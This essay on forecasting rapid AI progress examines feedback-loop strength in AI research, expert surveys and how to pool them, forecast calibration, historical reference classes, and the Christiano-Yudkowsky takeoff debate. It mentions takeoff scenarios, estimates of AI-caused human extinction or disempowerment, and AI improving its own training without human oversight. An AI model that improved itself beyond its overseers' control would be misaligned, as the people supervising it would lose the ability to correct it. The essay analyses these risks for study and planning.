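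The conclusion depends on r. If software progresses tenfold a year, the highest estimate in the earlier table, while research input triples, r is 2.1 and the required gain falls from 15% to about 7% per point. The engineers' 9% would then be enough. But technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, or 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points, which is well below both thresholds.

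A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. If its strength is Λ, each improvement leads to a further one Λ times as large, then another Λ² times as large, and so on. The total, including the original improvement, is 1/(1 − Λ) times the original. So if Λ stays constant, the pace settles at that multiple of what the other inputs alone would produce.

| Strength of the loop | Final pace compared with no loop |
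|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.56 (Cunningham and colleagues' rough figure) | 2.3 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |

As the strength approaches 1, small errors in measuring it cause large errors in the estimate of the final pace, although the pace also takes longer to settle. To rule out progress five times as fast as it would be without AI, a planner has to show that the strength will stay below 0.8, not just below 1.

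The loop's strength is also unlikely to stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues believe it has been rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The gain in research effort per point is therefore the input that drives the upper tail in their model. A rise in that gain could take the loop across the threshold even if r never changed.

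Progress could also cross the threshold only briefly. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no compute at all, the other would still need as much as before, so overall efficiency could at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. They also consider it plausible that an acceleration will mostly be limited to easily checked tasks.

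### Naam's estimate and the replies

Naam claimed in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the loop of AI speeding up AI research would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, but no sudden explosion without a conceptual breakthrough. He also notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

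If Naam measures strength in the same way as Cunningham and colleagues, his loop has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. With their other inputs, an extra ECI point would then raise research effort by only 1.5% to 3%, instead of 9%. This is close to what one would get from METR's survey of technical workers, so much of the disagreement may be about how far to trust the reports of Anthropic's engineers.

Naam relies on data about real research. OpenAI's models, working without human help, completed only 86% of tasks that take a person under 15 minutes, and a graph from Anthropic showed AI systems leading or collaborating on over 90% of research tasks but completing none autonomously. In his follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam adds that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many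 experiments. If experiments grow as a power of token use, the exponent is about 0.1, and doubling experiments takes roughly a thousand times as many tokens. But a limited supply of chips could hold down the number of experiments, and AI may help researchers choose better experiments rather than run more of them.

His follow-up deals mainly with running many AI agents in parallel. In the tests he reviews, adding agents solves many problems faster, but the benefit levels off quickly on harder problems. The clearest evidence from larger teams suggests that gains are logarithmic or weaker. Logarithmic gains mean that every tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount, which is too little to sustain the loop if each doubling of software efficiency requires a fixed percentage more research than the last.

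Naam contrasts this with a 2026 paper by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others. According to Naam, they assume that doubling research labour multiplies the rate of software progress by about 2.6 when the level of software stays the same. That corresponds to a λ of about 1.4, which would mean that researchers help each other more than they duplicate each other's work. Naam objects that this is an assumption and that tests of agent teams show much smaller gains. However, those tests measure how well teams of agents solve set problems, while a research organisation can also work on many separate problems at once. A high λ also does not guarantee a high r, because r depends on β as well.

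METR later estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is hard to reconcile with Naam's range. If AI accounts for 80% of that acceleration, as METR guesses, it has raised the pace about 1.7-fold, which corresponds to a loop strength of about 0.4. Naam's range allows at most 1.25-fold. A loop strength of 0.4 is still well below the threshold, but the estimate covers a single company and rests on data that outsiders can't check. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

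The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that little can be predicted from present measurements. In the passages that Smith quotes, he compares AI research to mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit addition to solving a famous open problem in about three years. Once AI matches the best human researchers, he expects each automated researcher to do about fifty times as much work per week as a person. The effect on progress depends on λ. If compute were not a constraint, fifty times as much labour would initially speed up software progress 1.5-fold if λ is 0.1, tenfold if it is 0.6, and about 220-fold with the value that Naam attributes to Chan and colleagues.

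## Collecting and pooling expert estimates

Models of AI research need inputs that nobody has measured well, such as the returns to research. Another approach is to ask experts how likely very rapid progress is. They can consider evidence that doesn't fit into a model, but they may share blind spots. Surveys also usually report the median answer, which is a problem for a planner who wants an upper limit, because about half of the experts gave a figure at least that high.

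### What AI researchers expect after human-level AI

AI Impacts has polled AI researchers since 2016, using nearly the same questions each time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round. The survey went to people who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI research venues. Of 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied. In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts had contacted only people who had published at two of these venues, the NeurIPS and ICML conferences. The change of sample probably matters little, because in 2023 respondents from those two conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else.

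The questions on rapid progress assume that high-level machine intelligence already exists, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents read an argument that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technology in general and AI in particular. According to the argument, this loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster" in less than five years. Respondents rated how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct". Other participants estimated the chance of explosive technological progress, or of AI that is vastly better than humans, 2 and 30 years after high-level machine intelligence.

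| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Explosive progress after 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive progress after 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans after 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans after 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Each median comes from between 213 and 386 answers, because participants received only some of the questions.

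The word "could" makes the first row hard to use. Someone may agree that a feedback loop could make progress ten times as fast and still think it unlikely. The 10% for AI vastly better than humans after two years is closer to what a planner needs, but it assumes that high-level machine intelligence has already been reached. The 2023 respondents' combined forecast gave a 10% chance of that happening by 2027. Multiplying the two figures gives a 1% chance of reaching it by 2027 and having vastly better AI two years later. This is probably too low, because progress would already have been unusually fast if high-level machine intelligence arrived that early.

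AI Impacts published a fourth round in September 2026, with answers from almost two years earlier, in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers analysed 1,580 responses from 19,874 invitations. The forecast date by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance of existing moved earlier again, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the new round. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, rose from 5% to 10%.

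### What distorts small probabilities

The wording of a question can change the answer by decades. In 2023, half of the respondents named the years by which machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and the others gave its probability by fixed years. The 50% date was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second. When Grace and colleagues asked about machines that could do every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date moved from 2047 to 2116, although a machine that can do all tasks can presumably do all jobs. In the fourth round, the gap between the task and occupation dates was still 56 years.

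Estimates of small probabilities are even more sensitive to the question's format. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and others in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the question included the odds of other rare events as examples. AI researchers may be less affected because they are more used to numbers. But a ministry that needs to know whether a probability is above or below 2% could get either answer from the same people, depending on how it asks.

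Respondents also tend to round to 1%, 5% or 10%, so someone who believes 2% may well write one of these instead. Apart from the 41–60% band, every median in the table is a multiple of ten. Between the third and fourth rounds, the median chance of extinction or disempowerment doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. If hardly anyone answers 7%, a small shift in opinion can double the median. Rounding can also hide a shift, so the steady 10% median for AI vastly better than humans might mask a real change from, say, 8% to 12%.

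Some answers are mistakes. In 2023, 196 participants gave probabilities that fell as the deadline moved later, which is impossible for an event that only has to happen by the deadline. Grace and colleagues removed these answers, but they could not detect a respondent who typed 1% instead of 0.1%, an error that raises a tail estimate tenfold.

The people who reply may also differ from those who don't. Suppose that 15% of the invited researchers respond and half of them give a probability of at least 10%. If we know nothing about the others, the share of all invited researchers who would do so could be anything from 7.5% to 92.5%. The true range is surely narrower. Grace and colleagues offered $50 for taking part, kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong views, and found no sign of a large bias. A bigger concern is the researchers who were never invited. Portfolio reports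 that the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, who are the ones who can see how good the unreleased models are. These companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts looks for names.

Experts are also often overconfident, which is hard to detect when the events they forecast are rare. Suppose one forecaster is well calibrated, so that events they give a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time, while events another forecaster gives a 1% chance happen 5% of the time. After 20 independent forecasts of 1%, the first has an 82% chance of having seen none of the events happen, and the second has a 36% chance. A record of 20 forecasts with no events is therefore only 2.3 times as likely for the well-calibrated forecaster. For the two years after human-level AI, there is no record to check, because no forecasts about that period have resolved.

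### Pooling 1%, 5% and 30%

Suppose three experts give the chance of very rapid AI progress as 1%, 5% and 30%. The median is 5% and the arithmetic mean is 12%. A third way to pool the estimates is to take the geometric mean of their odds, where odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The three experts' odds are 1/99, 5/95 and 30/70. The cube root of their product is 0.0611, which converts back to a probability of 0.0611/1.0611, or 5.8%.

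The table shows how each rule reacts when one expert takes a more extreme view.

| Estimates | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 30% | 5% | 5.8% | 12% |
| 0.01%, 5%, 30% | 5% | 1.3% | 11.7% |
| 1%, 5%, 90% | 5% | 14% | 32% |

The arithmetic mean suits a planner who thinks one of the experts is right but can't tell which. For the ministry whose preparations would save $50 billion, the expected saving is $0.5 billion if the first expert is right, $2.5 billion if the second is and $15 billion if the third is. The average is $6 billion, which is 12% of $50 billion. If the preparations cost $4 billion instead of $1 billion, they are worth buying at 12% but not at 5% or 5.8%. But one reckless answer can keep the mean high even when many careful people disagree. With 20 experts, a single answer of 90% adds 4.5 percentage points to the mean.

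The geometric mean of odds handles new evidence more consistently than the arithmetic mean. Suppose all three experts learn something that is three times as likely if rapid progress is coming as if it isn't. Everyone's odds triple, and the estimates become 2.9%, 14% and 56%. The geometric mean of odds is then 15.5%, whether the planner pools the estimates before or after the experts update. The arithmetic mean gives 29% if the planner pools first and 24% if the experts update first. But the geometric mean gives a lot of influence to anyone who is extremely confident. If the lowest original estimate falls from 1% to 0.01%, the pooled figure falls from 5.8% to 1.3%, and a single estimate of zero makes it zero. This is dangerous for a tail probability, because experts need very good evidence to justify 0.01% and a survey doesn't show whether they have it.

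By contrast, careless or extreme answers barely affect the median, which makes it useful in a survey of thousands of strangers. However, it ignores how high the answers in the upper half are. If 60% of experts say 1% and 40% say 50%, the median is 1% and the arithmetic mean is 20.6%. In real answers to the 2023 question on extinction or disempowerment, the mean was more than three times the median. Grace and colleagues averaged the respondents' probability distributions to estimate when machine intelligence will arrive, but they report medians for the questions on an intelligence explosion. The 10% might have been considerably higher if they had averaged those answers too.

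All three rules produce estimates, not upper bounds. To get a bound, a planner could look for a figure that most experts stay below. In the fourth round, 51% of respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. About three quarters therefore stay below 25%, which is two and a half times the median. But this limits only what most experts believe, and it bounds the true chance only if they aren't all wrong in the same direction. As Grace and colleagues point out, the average of many noisy guesses can be quite accurate, but only if the errors cancel out.

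### Panels compared with events

Recent forecasting errors have not cancelled out. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel called LEAP that asks AI experts, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events) and members of the public to forecast AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared these groups' forecasts, and his own as a panel member, with what happened.

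| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
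| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecast of 23% for LiveCodeBench Pro was well above the average in all three groups, so most forecasters missed by more than he did. He had expected a time horizon of six hours by the end of 2026, and that forecast still looked on track in October. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and they did so slightly. Someone who had read their "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have forecast well.

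In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, and progress then stayed on the new one. The forecasters were surprised that the faster trend continued, so their misses don't mean that AI made a sudden jump. The five rows of the table may all reflect this one mistake, so they are weaker evidence about forecasting skill than five unrelated misses would be.

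Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and there have been none. Naam found that forecasts based on benchmarks were too high for real research tasks. A planner who raises experts' estimates to correct for past errors should therefore raise those for benchmark scores, but not automatically those for Christiano's test of world output.

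The biggest surprise was in mathematics. Respondents to AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems in September 2026, although mathematicians may need years to validate it. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

### Tracing the 4% forecast

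AI progress also seemed to accelerate that autumn in ways that Daniel Kokotajlo gave about a 4% chance, according to *Quickly, There's No Time*. Kokotajlo is one of the researchers behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The 4% figure comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which the AI Futures Project published on 10 November.

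The original statement is narrower. In August the group had made forecasts with its AI Futures Model, using different inputs for different members. Kokotajlo's inputs gave the fastest progress, and with them the model produced a less than 4% chance that, in November 2026, AI would be speeding up overall AI progress to at least 1.7 times its historical pace. That figure is a model output, which may differ from what Kokotajlo believed after weighing everything else he knew. It also covers only the acceleration caused by AI.

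It isn't certain that the event happened. Lifland and colleagues derived the figure of 1.7 from METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration and of AI's share in it. The figure is almost exactly at the threshold, so the true value could easily be on either side. METR would not be surprised by a lower pace, at which AI's contribution would be only about 1.2 and the event would not have happened.

The group had already changed its mind several times. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. A major reason was that the new model assumed less help from AI before that point, an estimate that seemed too low a year later. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that companies would rather keep than all their human software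 engineers moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and felt "somewhat more confident".

The November revision was much larger and concerned the superhuman AI researcher, roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo had given such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median was around 2030. By November all the authors thought it would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

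They reached these dates in several ways. Extrapolating the recent improvement in AI's research taste gave July or September 2027, and extrapolating how much more productive employees say AI makes them gave mid-2028. They also filtered the AI Futures Model's simulated histories, keeping only those that matched METR's estimate for November. In those histories, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. Also requiring AI's speed-up to have been 1.2-fold in May moved the date later, because the speed-up then grows more slowly than in most of the histories that match only November.

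The filtered forecast comes from a part of the model's range that its authors had thought very unlikely. If the model was wrong about AI's contribution in 2026, its other assumptions may be wrong too, and filtering cannot correct them. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion. They wrote the post quickly and say it may contain modelling errors, though they think these are very unlikely to change the main result.

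A forecast can overestimate the pace of progress on one measure and underestimate it on another. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. But if METR is right, AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of the same scenario.

Other forecasters also changed their views after reading METR's report. Paul Christiano, who proposed the economic test for a fast takeoff, now predicts very rapid progress very soon. Zvi thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat under 50%, and that many people should have updated months earlier based on what the companies had already said. Because so many forecasters reacted to the same report, pooling their new estimates adds less information than pooling the same number of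 independent estimates would. If METR's estimate is too high, most of these forecasts are probably too early.

### What one unlikely event says about calibration

If the event did happen, and this had been Kokotajlo's only forecast, it would be some evidence against his calibration, because events given a well-calibrated 4% probability happen only one time in 25. But people noticed this forecast because it seemed to have failed. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes 25 independent forecasts of 4% has a 64% chance of seeing at least one of the events happen.

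How much the event should change our opinion of the model depends on what we thought before. Suppose we thought there was a 70% chance that the model is well calibrated and a 30% chance that its 4% events really happen 20% of the time. After one such event, the chance that it is overconfident rises from 30% to 68%. If METR's estimate leaves only a 50% chance that the event happened, the chance that the model is overconfident rises to 47%.

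Kokotajlo's wider record is good on technical questions. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the technical forecasts in Kokotajlo's essay *What 2026 Looks Like* held up, while most of the political, geopolitical and cultural ones did not. Kokotajlo correctly expected text predictors to become chatbots and then agents, and the largest training run of 2024 to use around 5×10²⁵ calculations. But the essay describes what he thought would happen, so it provides little evidence of how often events he gives a 4% chance occur.

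We would need far more cases to test that directly. Even if six out of 150 events forecast at 4% happened, exactly the expected share, the 95% upper limit on the real frequency would still be just under 8%. The forecasts would also have to be independent, but many forecasts about AI depend on whether the same trend continues.

Planners have to use the next forecast long before anyone collects 150 results. Under the same illustrative assumptions, they should have treated a model-based forecast of 4% as about 9% even before November, since 70% of 4% plus 30% of 20% is 8.8%. Given an even chance that the event happened, they should treat the next 4% forecast as about 12%.

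## Testing whether past technologies are comparable with AI

Limits based on past technologies apply to AI only if AI is comparable with those technologies, just as a forecaster's record is a guide to the next forecast only if the next question resembles the earlier ones. Sempere counted 4 large jumps in 50 technologies, which gave an upper limit of 17%, but that limit applies to AI only if AI could just as well have been one of the 50.

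Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability. Suppose we add AI to Sempere's 50 technologies, hide all the names, and learn that five of the 51 make a large jump at some point. If we would still give AI a 5 in 51 chance after seeing its name, we are treating it as exchangeable with the others. Otherwise, the limit needs an adjustment.

One way to adjust the historical rate for AI is to compare how common a feature of AI is among technologies that jumped and among those that didn't. If the feature is three times as common among those that jumped, AI's odds of a jump triple, which raises Sempere's 8% to 21% and the 17% limit to 39%. But nobody has measured these ratios for the features people usually mention, so often only the direction of the adjustment is clear. Multiplying several ratios also exaggerates the effect if the features tend to occur together.

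Sempere's percentage is the chance of a jump at any point in a technology's history, while planners mostly worry about a jump around human-level AI. If a jump were equally likely in each of ten decades, an 8% chance overall would mean about a 0.8% chance in any one decade. But the decade in which AI takes over AI research may not be typical.

### Differences that could make rapid progress more likely

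The most important difference claimed between AI and past technologies is that AI can do the research that improves AI. AI Impacts replies that feedback loops are common and very rarely become fast enough to dominate. For example, steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers have long used computers to design computer chips. AI Impacts said it would find the argument strong if quantitative models pointed to very fast growth. Several models now do, but only for some values of inputs that nobody has measured well. METR's guess that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration is more direct evidence that this loop is unusually strong, though it raises the probability of an acceleration more than that of a jump.

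Developers can also copy AI very quickly. A shipyard has to build each new ship, whereas a company that trains a better model can run it on thousands of chips within days. AI Impacts compares this to a new audio player, which also spreads easily but replaces one that was only slightly worse. Copying can therefore amplify a jump but can't cause one. This seems right for measures of ability such as the ECI. For economic output, fast copying removes a delay that used to make growth more gradual, since factories took decades to switch from steam to electric motors. Nuclear weapons spread slowly because they need rare materials and complex facilities, as Makrehchi (2025) notes in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, while AI models cost little to distribute once a developer has released them.

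Investment in AI is growing unusually fast, and a surge of money can cause a jump in progress. Paul Christiano thinks this explains much of DeepMind's success at Go, which few people had worked on much before. By his estimate, the 2017 program AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 Elo points (a rating scale for players) above the best program of 2012. At the earlier pace of about 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, which put AlphaGo Zero 11 years ahead of the trend. He lowered this to about ten years after allowing for additional hardware and inflated ratings. A lead of ten years would be a moderate jump by AI Impacts' definition. AI Impacts had not investigated the case, but said that a substantial jump on a metric people had already worked on would make it expect more such jumps.

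A surge like this is harder to repeat in a field that already receives a lot of funding. Christiano said in 2021 that he would take sudden jumps more seriously if the world had spent $100 billion on AI research in total and then spent $1 trillion in a single year.

Companies also use their strongest models internally before releasing them to the public. Suppose a company gains 29 points a year, as Anthropic does on its own index, and releases nothing for six months. Outsiders then see a rise of about 14 points in one day, which is a year of progress at the industry's usual pace, even though the company progressed steadily. Some earlier technologies were also developed in secret. British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography several years before academics published it in 1976, and the Manhattan Project was secret. Internal use makes surprises more likely and leaves less time to react,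 but it doesn't by itself make the technology advance in larger steps.

### Differences that could make it less likely

Research takes time even for a very intelligent researcher, because somebody has to run the experiments. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models this with a researcher who tests one hypothesis after another. With probability β, the researcher picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise the researcher picks at random from a pool in which a share r are productive. The chance that the next test is productive is

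β + (1 − β) × r.

Suppose β is 0.1 for people and 0.9 for a superintelligent AI. If a tenth of the hypotheses are productive, the AI succeeds 4.8 times as often, and this ratio never exceeds nine, however rare productive hypotheses are. Choosing better hypotheses doesn't make the tests faster. In Luuk's simulations of slow physical tests, which took 100 times as long as digital ones, even a researcher who always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time to finish, compared with 9.4 for the digital tests.

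The ninefold ceiling is only as reliable as the value of β for people. If people pick the best hypothesis once in a thousand attempts rather than once in ten, the ceiling is 900-fold. Real laboratories can also run many tests at once. Luuk accepts that purely digital work largely avoids the bottleneck, and much of AI research is digital, although it still needs computing power. The need for physical tests is therefore a better reason to expect gradual economic growth than to expect gradual gains on benchmarks.

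Products face a similar delay. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss the idea that developers have to let self-driving cars or travel-booking agents fail in real conditions and learn from the failures. Collecting this data takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects.

Another reason to expect smooth progress is that general ability is an average over many tasks. Suppose 20 abilities each vary around their trends with a standard deviation of 10 points. If they vary independently, the standard deviation of their average is only 2.2 points. But if every pair has a correlation of 0.5, it is 7.2 points, so averaging smooths progress much less when an advance improves everything at once.

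Average performance can also improve smoothly while usefulness jumps. To replace a human driver, a computer has to be good enough at every part of driving. By the time it masters the last part, it may be far better than people at others, such as noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve suddenly when it takes over. AI Impacts replies that people often combine their own skills with a machine's long before the machine can replace them. Drivers already leave navigation to computers. But they can't use a computer's reaction speed while steering themselves, so this reply applies only to some skills.

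The remaining difference is competition. Many well-funded teams are trying to improve the same models, and they take small gains as soon as these appear, which should leave few large ones. AI Impacts illustrates this with guns that become a hundred times as useful once their bullets reach 500 metres per second. Manufacturers whose guns reach only 100 metres per second would pay up to almost a hundred times as much to cross that threshold, so bullet speed might jump without a jump in value for money. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern, since their power per dollar made no visible jump.

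### Christiano, Yudkowsky and smooth progress

Christiano argued for smooth progress in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds. He expects that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will have built a slightly worse one that is already transforming the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in a series of written debates in 2021. Astral Codex Ten traces the disagreement to a 2008 debate in which Hanson expected a gradual AI revolution and Yudkowsky did not.

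Yudkowsky accepts that earlier versions will exist, but thinks they may have little effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did. In a chain reaction, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron produces an average of 0.999 new ones, 10,000 generations reduce their number to 0.005% of the original, whereas an average of 1.001 multiplies it about 22,000-fold. An AI system that is slightly better at improving itself could likewise have a far larger effect than the one before it.

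Christiano answered that if AI systems get steadily better at AI research, they should overtake human researchers when the two are about equally fast. He saw no reason why AI would overtake them only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds. He expected the doubling time to shrink from perhaps a year to six months and then three months, which would be very fast but would give some warning.

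They also disagree about how thoroughly the industry searches for improvements. Yudkowsky points out that the Wright brothers spent a tiny fraction of what the world spent on transport, and that DeepMind's team faced no similar competitor at Go. He argues that even if companies invest trillions in AI, the decisive system could be a cheap prototype in an area that others neglected. Christiano replies that prototypes usually start out worse than what they replace, and that by the time a new method matters, other companies have normally noticed it and invested. Early steam engines, for example, could only pump water, and inventors needed decades to make them efficient enough for locomotives.

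Much of the debate is about human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago and have similar brains, but only humans build nuclear reactors. Yudkowsky concludes that small changes in design can bring enormous gains across many subjects at once. Christiano thinks evolution selected for reproduction, not for the skills we find impressive, whereas AI developers select for usefulness. He argues that a chimpanzee-like AI built to be useful would be much more useful than a chimpanzee. AI Impacts adds that human success may owe more to language and shared inventions than to individual intelligence.

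Christiano also argues that the more probable his explanation was to begin with, the less we can learn from the human case. Suppose there is a 50% chance that he is right about evolution, and that if he is, a leap like ours was bound to happen whether or not intelligence is inherently prone to jumps. The leap is then at most twice as likely if intelligence is prone to jumps as if it isn't. Someone who started out thinking there was a 10% chance that intelligence is prone to jumps should raise that estimate to at most 18%. If Christiano's explanation had only a 10% chance of being right, the limit would be 53%. Yudkowsky objects that theories invented to explain away a few awkward cases often don't deserve a high prior.

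In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo criticises Christiano's reply but moves only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. He asks whether developers will continually pursue every simple and powerful change. If they miss some, finding one later could cause a leap in progress. A commenter replies that developers only need to judge AI systems by their usefulness, and don't have to be better at optimising than evolution.

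Some of the disagreement arises because people use "discontinuity" for different events. According to *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, the main question is whether early AGI systems improve mostly along their existing curves or whether new systems arrive on steeper ones. Katja Grace replied that by a discontinuity she usually means one system doing much better than the previous one. By her definition, a new system that started below the old one and then improved much faster would not be a discontinuity at first.

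Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find predictions that would distinguish their views. Christiano expected AI to move slowly through the human range on many tasks. He said that if a system could end the world without warning, products worth $100 billion a year should also appear without warning. Yudkowsky agreed that 10% growth in world output in one year, clearly due to AI, would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. Yudkowsky named few early signs of his own scenario, partly because he expects regulation to keep AI's economic effects small until very late. This makes his view hard to test, though it could still be right.

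Yudkowsky and Christiano did give different probabilities that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, and Christiano gave 8%, according to what appears to be his own comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The commenter adds that the exact deadline was never clear. In 2025 experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Because Yudkowsky had thought this at least twice as likely as Christiano did, it should at least double the odds in his favour. But Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, so although progress was faster than Christiano had expected, it didn't come in a jump.

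Results since then support both sides. The leap on ARC-AGI-3 looks little like slow progress through the human range, while the ECI stayed close to its trend. Christiano's argument is most useful for putting an upper bound on the chance of a large one-off jump in a measure that many companies are trying to improve. It does not put a low upper bound on acceleration, and he never claimed that it did.

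### Choosing the reference class

Both sides of this debate cite aircraft. Christiano lists them with computers, cars and solar panels as technologies that improved gradually, while Yudkowsky points to the Wright brothers' machine as a prototype that suddenly worked. Both descriptions are accurate, because Christiano is describing an industry's performance over decades and Yudkowsky is describing the moment when flight became possible.

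Makrehchi compares AI with nuclear technology for its risks, with the Industrial Revolution for its economic effects, and with personal computers, the internet and mobile phones for its continuity. He also lists seven historical upheavals, from the invention of writing to the internet, and concludes that none was a true singularity because institutions eventually absorbed them all. The table gives the exact binomial limit for his list and for several other possible reference classes.

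| Reference class | Event | Count | Share | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makrehchi's seven upheavals | True singularity | 0 of 7 | 0% | 35% |
| The same seven | Large jump or lasting acceleration | At least 2 of 7 | 29% | 66% |
| Sempere's technologies | Large, robust jump | 4 of 50 | 8% | 17% |
| AI Impacts' trends | Large, robust jump | 12 of 38 | 32% | 46% |
| Chess and image recognition | Jump of at least ten years | 0 of 2 | 0% | 78% |
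| Chess, image recognition and Go | Jump of at least ten years | 1 of 3 | 33% | 86% |

In the second row, nuclear weapons count as a jump and the Industrial Revolution as an acceleration. Someone could reassure a ministry by citing the first or fifth row without the limit, or alarm it by citing the second or the last. Adding Go to the AI trends raises the observed share from zero to a third, but this increase depends on whether Christiano's rough estimate of ten years is a little too high.

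So few past technologies closely resemble AI that using only those gives a limit too high to be of much use. Broader classes give lower limits but need a stronger assumption of exchangeability. An analyst can at least choose the class before looking at how often jumps occurred in it, choose it by what causes jumps rather than by superficial resemblance, and publish the results for the classes they rejected.

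Makrehchi also proposes tests for whether AI has left the old regime. One is whether simple scaling models still predict performance. AI still looks like an ordinary technology by that test, since GPT-6 Astra was close to the ECI trend. Another is whether AI systems materially improve their own training without human oversight. METR has some evidence of this, but people still direct the research. Makrehchi gives no numerical thresholds, so two analysts could apply his tests to the same data and disagree.

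### A limit on explosives in 1938

Nuclear weapons can be used to test a historical limit in hindsight. A forecaster in the autumn of 1938 might have wanted to bound the chance that someone would build, within ten years, an explosive a thousand times as powerful as TNT for its weight. Explosives had improved about fourfold in the previous thousand years, so the trend predicts a gain of 1.4% in a decade. No thousandfold jump had occurred in that time, so the Poisson method gives a 95% upper limit of 3.00/1,000, or 0.3% a year, which is 3% for the decade. The time-invariant version of Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 1% for the same period.

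Some experts would have given a lower estimate. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed talk of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Physicists had already known for decades that radioactive atoms release around a million times as much energy as atoms in a chemical reaction, but they lacked a way to release that energy quickly.

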